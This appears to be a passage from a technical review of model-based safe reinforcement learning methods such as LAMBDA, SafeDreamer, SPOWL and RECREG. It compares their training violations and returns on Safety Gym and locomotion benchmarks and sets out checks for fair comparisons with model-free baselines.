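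### Training a policy on imagined experience

MBPPO-Lagrangian doesn't plan before each action. It trains an ordinary policy with PPO-Lagrangian, mostly on trajectories from the ensemble. Jayant and Bhatnagar (2022), in *Model-based Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning via a Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithm*, describe a loop with four stages:

1. The agent collects real data with its current policy.
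2. The ensemble trains on the data. Each network predicts a mean and a spread for the next state.
3. The algorithm generates short imagined trajectories, choosing a network at random for each step, and uses them to update the policy and the Lagrangian penalty weight λ.
4. It then compares the new policy with the previous one in every network. If the new policy earns more reward in a large enough share of the networks, the algorithm returns to stage 3. Otherwise it goes back to stage 1 for more real data.

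The check in stage 4 stops the policy from training for too long on a model that no longer helps. However, it measures reward, not cost, which affects the process only through λ. A policy that earns more reward by driving through hazards therefore passes, while one that gives up reward to become safer can fail.

Because the imagined trajectories are much shorter than an episode, the cost limit has to be scaled down, as it does for short plans. Jayant and Bhatnagar multiply the limit d by a factor β:

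λ ← max(0, λ + η·(C_model − β·d))

C_model is the cost of the imagined trajectories and η is the step size. The obvious choice for β is the trajectory length divided by the episode length, which is 0.1 in Jayant and Bhatnagar's experiments. With their limit of 18, that allows 1.8 unsafe steps per trajectory. They found that this still led to real violations because the model's errors made the cost estimates unreliable. The instructions for their code set β to 0.02, which allows only 0.36 unsafe steps per trajectory, a fifth of the rate allowed in the real environment. Lower values of β reduced the real cost further but also reduced the return.

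The experiments with MBPPO-Lagrangian used modified versions of PointGoal2 and CarGoal2, with eight seeds. These versions had no vases, 15 hazards instead of 10, and shorter episodes of 750 steps. The limit of 18 unsafe steps per episode allows 2.4% of steps to be unsafe, almost the same as the usual 2.5%. After 450,000 steps, MBPPO-Lagrangian matched the return that PPO-Lagrangian reached after about 2 million, and it met the limit on both tasks. It earned more reward than SafeLOOP with a similar number of violations, and took much less time to run.

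Jayant and Bhatnagar report that MBPPO-Lagrangian needed a quarter to a third as many steps as PPO-Lagrangian and had about 60% fewer violations up to convergence. With the same violation rate per step, it would have had 67% to 75% fewer, so these figures imply that its rate was about 1.2 to 1.6 times as high. Total violations still fell because the model shortened training.

MPC-RCE, by contrast, had only 16 violations in 10,000 steps on PointGoal1, a cost rate of 0.0016, which is about a sixteenth of what the usual limit allows. Even if the count omits 50 violations from the random steps, the rate over all 15,000 steps would be only 0.0044. The rate is most likely low because the planner checks every action before the robot carries it out, whereas MBPPO-Lagrangian's policy acts without such a check and becomes safer only after λ has risen.

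The model-free agents in Jayant and Bhatnagar's comparison were all on-policy, so the results don't show whether a model-free agent with a replay buffer would have done as well.

### Evidence from locomotion tasks

Two related methods have results from outside Safety Gym, on tasks where robots run forwards or in a circle and must avoid falling over or coming too close to an obstacle.

Zanger and colleagues built constrained model-based policy optimization (constrained MBPO) around CPO. The policy trains on a mixture of real and imagined data. When the networks' predictions differ more, the algorithm uses a larger share of real data and cuts the imagined trajectories short. The table gives each method's total cost, in thousands, before it had a policy that met the limit and earned the stated return.

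| Task and required return | Constrained MBPO | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntSafe, 2,500 | 18 | 527 | 422 | 385 |
| HalfCheetahSafe, 3,000 | 58 | 100 | 515 | 223 |
| AntCircle, 2,000 | 107 | 2,395 | 1,548 | 1,576 |

This is close to total training cost up to the point of feasibility. The CPO column is the most informative because constrained MBPO uses CPO to update its policy. With the model, total cost was lower by a factor of 29 on AntSafe and 22 on AntCircle, but only 1.7 on HalfCheetahSafe. Constrained MBPO needed 10 to 20 times fewer steps than the model-free methods. If that range also holds for HalfCheetahSafe, constrained MBPO incurred at least six times as much cost per step there as CPO. Zanger and colleagues acknowledge that their agents kept to the limit slightly less consistently during training.

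The experiments used four seeds for constrained MBPO and only two for each baseline. Constrained MBPO had an advantage over MPC-RCE because it calculated the costs of imagined states with a known formula instead of learning them.

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, also assume that the designer can specify which states are unsafe. Their method, SMBPO, adds imagined trajectories to SAC. When a trajectory reaches an unsafe state, it stays there and receives a reward of −C at every later step. Thomas and colleagues show how large C has to be for the best policy to avoid danger:

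C > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max

Here r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step, and H is the number of steps within which an unavoidable accident must happen. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and H = 10, C only has to exceed about 0.11. A small penalty is enough because the agent keeps receiving it forever. The proof assumes that the model's set of possible next states always includes the true one.

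The experiments compared SMBPO with four model-free safe methods on four running robots, using five seeds, and plotted return against total violations. SMBPO reached competitive returns with far fewer violations than the model-free methods. The comparison also included MBPO, which is the same algorithm with the penalty C set to 0. MBPO is a useful control because it has the same model, but danger affects its return only through the future reward lost when an episode ends early.

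### How model errors become real violations

A small prediction error can cause an accident. Suppose the model predicts that the robot will clear a hazard by two centimetres, so the planner accepts the action. If the robot then slides three centimetres further than predicted, it enters the hazard. Maximising reward favours such close passes, because the shortest safe route usually runs along the edge of the hazard.

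Errors also grow along an imagined trajectory because the model uses each predicted state as the input for the next prediction. Short trajectories limit this, but they can miss dangers that are already unavoidable. Thomas and colleagues give the example of a car that has not yet hit a pedestrian but is too close to stop. An agent that looks only one step ahead detects the danger too late to avoid it. Thomas and colleagues tried imagined trajectories of five and ten steps, and ten worked slightly better.

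The cost model's problem is that unsafe data are rare. If 16 of 10,000 stored states are unsafe, a classifier that labels every state safe is 99.84% accurate but detects no unsafe states. Liu and colleagues store safe and unsafe states separately and limit the ratio between them in the training data. Unsafe examples become rarer as the agent gets better at avoiding danger. Jayant and Bhatnagar similarly note that a cautious agent explores less, so the dynamics model's data cover fewer situations. They found this problem more pronounced on DoggoGoal1, where the robot has many joints.

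Zanger and colleagues derived a bound on how far model errors can raise the real cost of a new policy. In simplified form, the extra cost is at most:

4·δ·ε / (1 − γ), where ε = ε_π·ε_m + γ/(1 − γ) · (ε_π² + 2·ε_π·ε_m)

The term ε_π measures how much the policy has changed, ε_m is the largest error in the model's predicted probabilities, and δ is the largest one-step error in the estimated cost. If the policy hasn't changed, ε_π is zero and so is the bound, however bad the model is, so the danger comes from changing the policy based on wrong predictions.

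The bound is too loose to guarantee much. With γ = 0.99, δ = 1, and ε_π and ε_m both 0.01, the extra discounted cost could reach 11.9, while a limit of 25 per 1,000 steps corresponds to a discounted cost of 2.5. With a perfect model the bound would still be 4.0, so model error accounts for about two thirds of it. Zanger and colleagues recognize that the exact bound is impractical, and their algorithm controls the average disagreement between the networks instead of the largest error. In their tests, stopping trajectories when disagreement built up clearly helped, but the benefit of adjusting the share of real data was less certain.

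SMBPO's theory uses the worst next state possible under the model, but Thomas and colleagues got better results by averaging over the networks. They suspect that the worst case made the agent too conservative and harmed exploration. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2022) use a rule between these two in *Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Uncertainty-Aware Reachability Certificate*. They estimate the distribution of the worst future violation and require a chosen quantile of it to be safe. With the 90% quantile, for example, the agent would ignore the worst tenth of the predictions. During training, a second, safety-only policy takes over whenever the planned action fails this test. They report far fewer training violations than their baselines at similar returns, on tasks including path tracking and navigation.

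An ensemble that works well on running robots may still fail in Safety Gym. Zanger and colleagues' method performed poorly there in preliminary experiments, which they blamed on observations that reveal only part of the environment and strong correlations between the quantities to be predicted. Lidar has both problems, because each bin records only the nearest object of its kind and all the bins change together when the robot turns. Liu and colleagues replaced the lidar with the relative coordinates of objects, and Jayant and Bhatnagar also used observations that are easier to predict. Zanger and colleagues instead suggested more elaborate models, including ones with memory and latent space models for camera images.

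## Results for latent world models

A latent world model learns a compact description of the situation, called the latent state, and makes its predictions there, so researchers don't have to simplify the observations themselves. This makes it practical to learn from camera images. The agents below trained for 1 to 5 million steps, far more than MPC-RCE's 10,000 on PointGoal1 but fewer than the 10 million of the 2019 baselines.

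### How a latent world model learns

Most of these agents use a design called the recurrent state space model, which also underlies a well-known family of agents called Dreamer. A colour image of 64 × 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers, yet it shows nothing behind the robot, so the model needs a memory as well. It describes the situation at step t with a memory, hₜ, and a summary of the latest observation, zₜ. At each step, the model does four things:

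1. It updates the memory from the previous latent state and action: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁).
2. It guesses zₜ from the memory alone, before it receives the new image.
3. It calculates zₜ again from the memory and the image together.
4. It reconstructs the image from hₜ and zₜ, and predicts the reward and the cost.

Training reduces the sum of four errors:

loss = image error + reward error + cost error + gap between the guess in step 2 and the result of step 3

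The image error makes the latent state keep information about what the robot sees. The gap term trains the model to predict the latent state without the image, as it must when it simulates future steps.

To train a policy, the algorithm takes latent states from stored episodes, lets the policy choose an action in each, and predicts the next latent state with steps 1 and 2. It repeats this for about 15 imagined steps, after which two learned value functions, called critics, estimate the remaining reward and cost. All of these components are neural networks, so the algorithm can calculate how a small change in an action would alter the predicted reward and cost, and adjust the policy accordingly. An on-policy method such as PPO has to estimate these effects from the results of the actions it tried.

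### LAMBDA

*Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022) introduced LAMBDA, listed in OmniSafe as LA-MBDA. It trains a policy on trajectories simulated by its world model, using a form of the Lagrangian method, and accounts for model errors by using several plausible versions of the model.

Training an ensemble of large image models would take a lot of memory. LAMBDA trains one network and keeps a running record of the average and spread of its weights as training moves them around. It then draws five sets of weights from a normal distribution with that average and spread. Each set is a slightly different world model that fits the data about equally well. From the same starting state and with the same policy, the five models predict five returns, Rⱼ, and five costs, Cⱼ. LAMBDA uses the highest of each:

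maximise over π: max over j of Rⱼ(π), subject to max over j of Cⱼ(π) ≤ d

Suppose the five models predict returns of 8, 9, 9, 10 and 14, and costs of 12, 15, 18, 20 and 31. LAMBDA uses the return of 14 and the cost of 31, even if they come from different models. If the cost limit is 25, LAMBDA makes the policy safer, although four of the five models already predict a cost below the limit. Optimism about reward encourages the agent to try promising behaviour, and if the return is lower than predicted, the new data correct the model. Pessimism about cost steers the agent away from behaviour if any of the five models predicts a cost above the limit. This reasoning assumes that the true environment is among the models LAMBDA could draw.

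LAMBDA generates 12 million imagined steps for each real episode of 1,000 steps. After each episode, it makes 100 updates, each using 32 stored sequences of 50 steps. From every stored step, it imagines a 15-step future in each of the five models.

As et al. tested LAMBDA on the SG6 tasks with a cost limit of 25 and five seeds. The agent received only images from the robot's viewpoint. In the table below, the return and episodic cost come from ten test episodes. The last two columns show each method's published cost rate multiplied by its number of training steps, after undoing the normalisation for TRPO-Lagrangian.

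| Task | LAMBDA's steps | Return | Episodic cost | Cost rate | LAMBDA's unsafe steps in training | TRPO-Lagrangian's unsafe steps in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 1 million | 18.8 | 11.2 | 0.034 | 34,000 | 290,000 |
| PointGoal2 | 1 million | 13.3 | 9.1 | 0.043 | 43,000 | 570,000 |
| CarGoal1 | 1 million | 16.7 | 23.1 | 0.036 | 36,000 | 270,000 |
| PointPush1 | 2 million | 0.3 | 21.4 | 0.017 | 34,000 | 170,000 |
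| PointButton1 | 2 million | 5.4 | 21.7 | 0.038 | 76,000 | 280,000 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 2 million | 5.9 | 11.4 | 0.046 | 92,000 | 3,700,000 |

LAMBDA's final policies met the limit on all six tasks, which none of the three baselines (CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian) managed. During training, however, its cost rate exceeded 0.025, the rate that corresponds to the limit, on every task except PointPush1, where it barely learned to push the box. Its normalised cost rate averaged 0.466, compared with 0.399 for TRPO-Lagrangian and 0.407 for PPO-Lagrangian, so its average training step was slightly more dangerous than theirs. It had 4 to 40 times fewer unsafe steps in total because the baselines trained for longer (10 million steps, or 100 million on DoggoGoal1). MBPPO-Lagrangian also had fewer violations in total but more per step.

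LAMBDA's normalised average return on SG6 was 1.53, more than twice CPO's 0.70, but most of that came from a score of 5.4 on DoggoGoal1. That score implies the unconstrained PPO agent used for normalisation earned only about 1.1 there. Without DoggoGoal1, LAMBDA's average falls to 0.75 and CPO's rises to 0.98, though CPO violated the limit on every task. TRPO-Lagrangian, which came much closer to staying within the limit, averaged 0.38.

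LAMBDA was probably at a disadvantage because it relied on a camera, while the baselines used Safety Gym's pseudo-lidar, which detects objects even when others block the view. In PointPush1, the box hides the goal from the camera while the robot is pushing the box. When As and colleagues made the box partly transparent, LAMBDA solved the task safely. On DoggoGoal1, it learned to walk without direct readings of the robot's joint angles.

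Three further experiments show which parts of LAMBDA matter:

- Without the cost penalty, the agent earned about the same return on PointGoal1, CarGoal1 and PointButton1, so safety cost little reward there. The paper is inconsistent about PointGoal2, which the main text describes as similar and a caption lists as an exception.
- With Liu and colleagues' planner in place of the trained policy, but the same world model, performance was considerably worse. The planner had no critic to estimate what happens beyond its short plans, so it often failed to find a goal that was out of view. LAMBDA's policy learned to turn around until the goal appeared.
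- With the average of the five models in place of the highest values, the agents were less safe and earned less, and they failed to solve PointButton1.

The last experiment is evidence for using the models' disagreement, but because it removes the optimism and the pessimism together, it can't show how much of the safety came from pessimism about cost.

### Safe SLAC and the boundary between the families

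All three of LAMBDA's baselines discard their data after each update, so LAMBDA's advantage could come from reusing stored experience rather than from training on imagined futures. Safe SLAC offers a partial test because it also reuses stored experience but never plans with its model or trains on imagined futures. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning from Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation*, Hogewind, Simão and colleagues (2022) trained Safe SLAC's latent model to predict the next image, reward and cost, much as LAMBDA's does. The latent state is the input to a constrained version of soft actor-critic, whose policy and critics learn from stored real steps.

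Safe SLAC is model-free if a model-based method is defined as one that uses predictions to plan or to train a policy. It is an off-policy agent that learns its representation of images by predicting them. Later papers nevertheless count it as model-based. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) lists it among the model-based baselines, although the paper's comparison of methods marks it as using no planning. When counting wins for each family, it is better to decide where Safe SLAC belongs before looking at the scores.

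Safe SLAC did about as well as LAMBDA. With three seeds and a cost limit of 25, it got a higher return on PointGoal1 and CarGoal1. On PointGoal2 it needed about 40% more steps to match LAMBDA's return, but then kept improving. Like LAMBDA, it failed on PointPush1. On DoggoGoal1 its return was much higher than LAMBDA's, but its cost was slightly above the limit. When Hogewind and colleagues tripled the rate at which the penalty weight λ adapts, the agent became much safer but got a lower return.

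Safe SLAC is difficult to reproduce because it is sensitive to this rate and the paper gives two different values for it. The text gives a default of 2 × 10⁻⁶, but the table of settings gives 2 × 10⁻⁴, a hundred times higher. Huang and colleagues list the higher value for their rerun.

These results suggest that much of LAMBDA's speed advantage over the 2019 baselines comes from storing data and learning a good representation, since Safe SLAC does both without imagination. The evidence is limited because Hogewind and colleagues took LAMBDA's scores from the earlier paper instead of rerunning it. They also published only test costs, so we cannot tell which agent committed more safety violations during training.

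### SafeDreamer

SafeDreamer builds on DreamerV3, a later version of the Dreamer agent that inspired LAMBDA. Huang and colleagues wanted policies with almost no violations, and tried three ways of getting them from the same kind of world model:

- OSRP plans before each action. It imagines 500 action sequences of 15 steps, refines them over six rounds, and keeps those with the highest reward among the ones whose predicted cost is within the limit. If too few qualify, it keeps those with the lowest cost.
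- OSRP-Lag also plans, but ranks the acceptable sequences by reward minus a penalty for long-term cost, which a critic estimates. This lets it take account of dangers more than 15 steps away.
- BSRP-Lag trains a policy in imagination with a Lagrangian penalty, as LAMBDA does. It acts without planning and so responds faster.

A cost limit of 2 per 1,000 steps allows a 15-step plan to have a predicted cost of at most 0.03. Huang and colleagues did not set the limit to zero for image tasks, because the learned cost model may predict a tiny cost even when the agent is completely safe. With a limit of zero, the planner would then reject every plan.

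Huang and colleagues trained the agents from images for 2 million steps, with five runs on each of five tasks: PointGoal1, PointGoal2, PointPush1, PointButton1 and CarGoal1. BSRP-Lag earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, and its final costs were 94.3% lower. The researchers reran LAMBDA with a cost limit of 2 instead of 25, so the limit of 25 does not explain the difference.

Other differences did favour SafeDreamer. LAMBDA compares the limit with the average of its cost estimates over an imagined future, while BSRP-Lag uses their sum, which is 15 times larger and makes the same limit much stricter. Huang and colleagues also kept LAMBDA's original starting penalties, which As and colleagues recommend retuning for other safety tasks. The 94.3% reduction is therefore a difference between two complete systems, and some of it may come from DreamerV3 or from the settings.

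A comparison with plain DreamerV3 better isolates the effect of the safety mechanism. On PointGoal1 and PointPush1, SafeDreamer matched DreamerV3's reward with almost no cost. On FormulaOne, a racetrack task in Safety-Gymnasium, its return was about a fifth lower (25.3 against 32.2), but its cost was 0.4 instead of 56.4.

How an agent used its model affected results differently across tasks. On PointButton1, where obstacles move, planning with OSRP got more reward than BSRP-Lag's trained policy. On PointPush1, the best strategy is to wedge the robot's head into a gap in the box and push. BSRP-Lag learned to do this, but the planners rarely found it among the short random action sequences they sampled. On PointGoal2, OSRP-Lag's long-term cost estimates made it more cautious than OSRP.

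Huang and colleagues also gave a planner the real simulator in place of a learned model. The planner still struggled to stay safe on PointButton1 because it looked only 15 steps ahead and had no critic to estimate later costs. Better predictions alone would therefore not make such a planner safe.

When Huang and colleagues removed image reconstruction from SafeDreamer's training on PointGoal1, the reward rose more slowly and the cost did not fall. This is probably because a cost of 0 or 1 at each step carries too little information to teach a network what a hazard looks like. A larger latent state reduced the cost further on PointGoal2.

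A second set of experiments used numerical observations and covered only PointGoal1 and CarGoal1. SafeDreamer earned more reward and had lower costs than CPO, PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian, two versions of Sauté RL and MBPPO-Lagrangian. MBPPO-Lagrangian's reward stopped rising once its cost had become low. SafeDreamer had some advantage here because it calculated costs from the predicted observations instead of using its learned cost model. All the model-free methods in this comparison were on-policy.

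The near-zero costs are for finished policies. Huang and colleagues write that their agents behaved safely from the start of training. They define the cost rate as one of their measures but give no cost rates in their text to support this claim. The most useful figures come from a later study by another group.

### SPOWL and the case against SafeDreamer

Latyshev and colleagues ran SafeDreamer alongside their own method, SPOWL, for 5 million steps on seven tasks. All agents received lidar and motion-sensor readings instead of images.

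SPOWL's latent world model predicts future latent states, rewards and costs, and has no decoder to reconstruct observations. The agent trains a cautious policy and also plans three steps ahead, searching for action sequences with at least as much predicted reward as those the policy suggests and no more predicted cost. Before acting, it uses its critics to compare the first planned action with the policy's action, and takes the planned one only if it is at least as good on both reward and cost. Planned actions made up more than 60% of the actions taken.

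Each cell below gives the final return, final episodic cost and average number of unsafe steps per 1,000 training steps. CPO and CVPO had a cost limit of 25.

| Task | SPOWL | SafeDreamer | CPO | CVPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 26.9 / 1.5 / 13.3 | 12.0 / 10.3 / 16.0 | 19.2 / 31.0 / 27.5 | 15.3 / 22.9 / 29.6 |
| PointGoal2 | 13.7 / 4.8 / 28.0 | 5.2 / 0 / 22.1 | 3.2 / 26.1 / 35.4 | 2.0 / 22.6 / 39.1 |
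| PointPush1 | 18.7 / 1.8 / 10.3 | 12.5 / 7.3 / 7.1 | 2.4 / 25.5 / 25.4 | 10.4 / 25.8 / 25.3 |
| PointButton1 | 10.0 / 5.4 / 26.9 | 0.1 / 0.3 / 15.9 | 1.3 / 22.8 / 33.6 | 10.1 / 53.6 / 35.8 |
| CarGoal1 | 31.3 / 1.0 / 11.3 | 6.6 / 0 / 12.7 | 21.6 / 25.6 / 32.1 | 20.2 / 34.8 / 28.3 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 19.0 / 0.3 / 28.6 | 1.1 / 0 / 26.0 | 0 / 0 / 22.4 | 0 / 0 / 33.2 |
| AntGoal1 | 38.9 / 2.0 / 27.5 | 0.2 / 0 / 21.8 | 0 / 0 / 46.6 | 4.3 / 41.5 / 59.8 |

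A policy can reach a final cost at or near zero after many violations during training. SafeDreamer ended with no violations on PointGoal2, but it averaged 22.1 unsafe steps per 1,000 during training, or about 110,000 in total. SPOWL's final policy on DoggoGoal1 had a cost of 0.3, after about 143,000 unsafe steps in training. Latyshev and colleagues acknowledge that SPOWL can violate safety early in training and describe this as an unsolved problem.

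SafeDreamer's safety also came with much lower reward. It earned 45% of SPOWL's return on PointGoal1, 21% on CarGoal1 and almost nothing on PointButton1. Its PointGoal1 result is far worse than the one Huang and colleagues reported, possibly because the observations differed. Huang and colleagues used images, or numerical observations they had changed to be easier to predict, while Latyshev and colleagues used ordinary lidar.

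All agents trained for the same number of steps, so their cost rates are comparable. PPO-Lagrangian with a cost limit of 2 is the best baseline for SPOWL, because SPOWL also aims for very low costs. On the five Point and Car tasks, SPOWL had between 16% (PointPush1) and 47% (CarGoal1) fewer unsafe steps and earned at least three times as much reward. This reduction is far smaller than the factors of 4 to 40 between LAMBDA and TRPO-Lagrangian, which came from training LAMBDA for less time. On DoggoGoal1 and AntGoal1, SPOWL had more unsafe steps than PPO-Lagrangian, which earned almost no reward there.

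A world model does not by itself make training safer. Latyshev and colleagues tested TD-MPC2, which ignores safety and supplied the design for SPOWL's world model. It averaged 51.5 unsafe steps per 1,000 on PointGoal1, compared with 13.3 for SPOWL and 36.1 for PPO-Lagrangian with a limit of 25. Strict safety can also reduce SPOWL's return, which was half of TD-MPC2's on PointGoal2 and 30% of it on PointButton1.

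The comparison with CVPO, the only off-policy model-free method in the table, is less convincing. Latyshev and colleagues' CVPO agent achieved much lower returns on PointGoal1 and PointButton1 in 5 million steps than Liu, Zhang and Cong's did in 3 million. Liu, Zhang and Cong's finer lidar may account for some of the gap. If the higher returns reflect what CVPO can do, SPOWL has no clear advantage in return on PointGoal1 or CarGoal1, though its final cost is much lower.

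Pessimistic cost estimates sometimes hurt performance in SPOWL's ablations. When Latyshev and colleagues trained the cost critic on the highest estimate in its ensemble, it overestimated costs and the policy got worse. With the lowest estimate, the agent violated safety constraints dangerously often. The average worked best. Using the highest estimate to update the policy generally made it safer, but on PointGoal2 and PointPush1 it reduced reward with no gain in safety. SPOWL therefore uses the average for long-term cost and the worst-case estimate only for the few steps in its plans.

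They also found that adding a decoder reduced reward without improving safety, whereas SafeDreamer needed one. The difference in input could explain this, because lidar already gives the distance to each hazard, while an agent that sees only pixels has to learn what hazards look like.

### Why the Doggo results conflict

LAMBDA learned DoggoGoal1 from images in 2 million steps, and Safe SLAC learned it too. In Latyshev and colleagues' experiments, SafeDreamer, a newer method related to LAMBDA, scored only 1.1 after 5 million steps, even though it had direct readings from the robot's body.

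Latyshev and colleagues write that model-free methods learned both DoggoGoal1 and AntGoal1 while SafeDreamer stagnated. Their table supports this only for AntGoal1, where PPO-Lagrangian with a limit of 25 reached a return of 5.1 and CVPO reached 4.3, both far below SPOWL's 38.9. On DoggoGoal1, every model-free method scored 0, slightly below SafeDreamer.

SafeDreamer failed on AntGoal1 because, according to Latyshev and colleagues, it could not begin to collect data. Its implementation needs episodes longer than 16 steps, and an Ant episode can end sooner. The failure is a software fault, so it is little evidence about world models.

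One proposed explanation for the DoggoGoal1 result is that Dreamer-based methods struggle when a robot has many joints to control. That can't be the whole explanation, because LAMBDA is also a Dreamer-based method. The cost limit is a more likely cause. LAMBDA was allowed 25 unsafe steps per episode, whereas SafeDreamer was designed for almost none. A strict limit may have taught the robot to stand still before it learned to walk, as the penalty may have done to PPO-Lagrangian's Doggo in 2019. SafeDreamer's final cost of zero on this task is consistent with this, but SPOWL learned to walk under a strict limit, so strictness alone doesn't prevent learning.

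Other differences may have contributed. SafeDreamer repeats each action four times by default, while LAMBDA repeats it twice, so SafeDreamer's agent has coarser control over its legs. Huang and colleagues never tested SafeDreamer on Doggo or Ant, so Latyshev and colleagues ran it on robots for which nobody had tuned it. Running SafeDreamer on DoggoGoal1 with a limit of 25, and DreamerV3 with no limit, would show whether the safety mechanism or the world model is responsible.

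### Changing only the safety mechanism

Most of these comparisons change both the world model and the safety mechanism. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) keeps the world model fixed. It builds on DreamerV3 and compares its method with DreamerV3 without safety measures, DreamerV3 with a Lagrangian penalty, and an earlier method that also checks actions by simulating them in latent space. The Safety Gym experiments use image observations on PointGoal1, PointGoal2 and CarGoal1.

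RECREG trains two policies. The task policy maximises reward, and the backup policy only tries to avoid violations. Before each real action, the agent goes through these steps:

1. The task policy proposes an action.
2. The world model imagines many futures that begin with that action and continue under the backup policy.
3. The agent calculates the share of those futures that contain a violation.
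4. If the share is above a threshold, the backup policy chooses the action instead.

The test checks whether the agent could still get to safety after taking the proposed action. This permits some bold actions that a planner would reject because continuing with the task policy would be unsafe. A Lagrangian penalty changes how likely the policy is to choose an action but does not block any particular one. Goodall and Belardinelli report that RECREG reliably reduced violations in their image-based experiments and achieved good returns compared with similar DreamerV3 agents. On the Atari game Seaquest, it achieved higher returns than the other methods and kept violations low. Every agent in this comparison has a world model, so the results are evidence about how to use one but can't show whether having one helps.

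Their proofs show why such a check can't protect an agent at the start of training. The proofs apply to environments with finitely many states, and they require the error in the model's predicted probabilities to be no more than the tolerated risk divided by the number of steps imagined. With the Seaquest settings, a tolerated risk of 0.01 and 30 steps, the error could be at most about 0.0003 for every state and action. To guarantee that from data, the agent would have to try each action in each state many times, on the order of 9 million multiplied by the number of states. A neural network can generalise and may need far less data, but then the guarantee depends on assuming that the model is accurate.

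As and colleagues had named safety during learning as the main open question for LAMBDA, and suggested giving the model prior knowledge of which states are unsafe. *ActSafe* (2024) compares how well its agent and the baselines LAMBDA, SafeDreamer and CPO keep to the limit while learning Safety Gym tasks from images. The method adds an incentive to explore to the task's reward, and uses the model's uncertainty to keep that exploration safe. *ActSafe* reports better safety and performance than the baselines. It also acknowledges that a neural network with random initial weights can't practically ensure safety without some prior knowledge, which an agent with no data would need to predict its first accident.

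## Checking that the conditions were equal

When a model-based agent beats PPO-Lagrangian, the two agents may also have differed in their sensors, training steps, earlier data, computing time or tuning. The checks below start with differences you can usually find in a paper's appendix and end with ones that may require rerunning code. A difference that put the winner at a disadvantage makes its result more convincing.

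### 1. Observations

Researchers often change what a model-based agent perceives because some inputs are easier to predict than others. For MPC-RCE, Liu and colleagues replaced Safety Gym's pseudo-lidar with the relative coordinates of objects, which a dynamics model learns more easily. They also removed noisy sensor readings, such as the vertical axis of the accelerometer. On PointGoal1, 20 coordinates (two for each of ten objects) could replace 48 lidar readings. The coordinates could also include a hazard that the lidar omits because a nearer one lies in the same direction.

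It is unclear whether the model-free baselines received the same input. Liu and colleagues describe the coordinates as the observations used in "our approach", and they took CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian from OpenAI's code with its original settings, which suggests that the baselines kept the lidar. If so, better input may explain part of MPC-RCE's advantage, though probably not most of a 400-fold difference in training steps.

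For SafeDreamer, Huang and colleagues added a rear camera in the image tasks to give planners more information, and changed the state vector in the numerical tasks to make it easier to model. An agent with only a front camera has to turn around to find a goal behind it, as LAMBDA learned to do. They write that all experiments used "identical settings", which implies that the baselines received the same inputs. But the baselines came from five separate code bases, so this is worth confirming in the code. One quick test is to check the width of the first layer of a baseline's network, which is 60 for the standard PointGoal1 observations.

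LAMBDA's camera, by contrast, put it at a disadvantage against baselines with lidar, which makes its higher return more impressive.

If the inputs differ, the best remedy is to train both methods on both kinds of input. Training only the baseline on the new input would show whether the baseline benefits too, but not whether the model-based method still works with ordinary sensors. This is worth testing because SafeDreamer had low returns on ordinary lidar in Latyshev and colleagues' experiments.

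### 2. Environment steps

Liu and colleagues' learning curves show the model-based agents' progress over a short run. Flat dashed lines mark the level the model-free agents reached after 10 million steps. At 10,000 steps, the graph therefore compares a model-based agent with a model-free one that has had up to 1,000 times as much data. It shows whether the model-based agent matches the model-free agent's eventual performance, but not how the two compare after equal training.

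Yarden As and colleagues compare LAMBDA with its baselines at both unequal and equal numbers of training steps. Their learning curves show the baselines after 10 million steps, or 100 million for Doggo. For their table of normalised scores, they recorded every method's results after the same number of steps, either 1 million or 2 million depending on the task. Unconstrained PPO's implied return of about 1.1 on DoggoGoal1 supports this reading of the table, because it is far too low for an agent that has had 100 million steps to learn to walk.

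This affects the estimates of training cost given earlier with LAMBDA's results. The figure of 290,000 unsafe steps for TRPO-Lagrangian on PointGoal1 is extrapolated to 10 million steps from the cost rate over the first million. Over that first million, TRPO-Lagrangian took about 29,000 unsafe steps and LAMBDA took 34,000. Across all six tasks, the totals at equal steps are about 278,000 for TRPO-Lagrangian and 315,000 for LAMBDA. LAMBDA took more unsafe steps on four tasks, fewer on PointGoal2 and about the same number on PointPush1.

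LAMBDA therefore incurs fewer violations only if it finishes learning sooner. As and colleagues measured how many steps the baselines needed to match LAMBDA's final return. Adding up each baseline's costs to that point would show how many violations it incurred in reaching the same return.

Repeated actions can also distort the step count. SafeDreamer holds each action for four environment steps, so it makes 250 decisions in an episode of 1,000 steps. A run of 2 million decisions would be 8 million environment steps. Huang and colleagues also raised the repeat from two to four for LAMBDA and Safe SLAC because it helped in visual environments. They list no action repeat in their settings for the model-free baselines.

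Repeating actions also lets the planner detect dangers further ahead, because a 15-decision plan covers 60 environment steps when each action lasts four steps. The software must add up the costs of all four steps. If it kept only the last one, a robot that spent 12 steps in a hazard would register a cost of 3 instead of 12.

It is easy to make a similar mistake when converting steps to real time. As and colleagues estimate that training the Point robot would take about 30 minutes in real life, which is 1 million times the simulator's time increment of 0.002 seconds. But by default, each environment step in Safety Gym advances the simulation by ten increments, so the robot would need about five and a half hours.

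### 3. Data outside the count

Model-based agents usually start with a period of random actions, as MPC-RCE did. Huang and colleagues list 60,000 warm-up steps in the settings for Safe SLAC. LAMBDA starts with data from a random policy or an existing dataset, but As and colleagues don't give the amount. A few thousand extra steps matter much more in a run of 10,000 steps than in a run of 1 million.

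A method that starts from an existing dataset can leave far more violations uncounted. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) presents DROPJ, a method that first trains a world model on recordings of a car-racing game. A person then drives inside this learned simulator, compares pairs of short clips and marks unsafe behaviour. This feedback trains a reward model, which a planner uses to drive in the actual game. The researchers describe the method as "completely safe during training", with zero unsafe states, because all training takes place in the learned simulator. By comparison, DRQV2, a model-free agent that learned in the actual game, spent about 50,000 steps on the grass.

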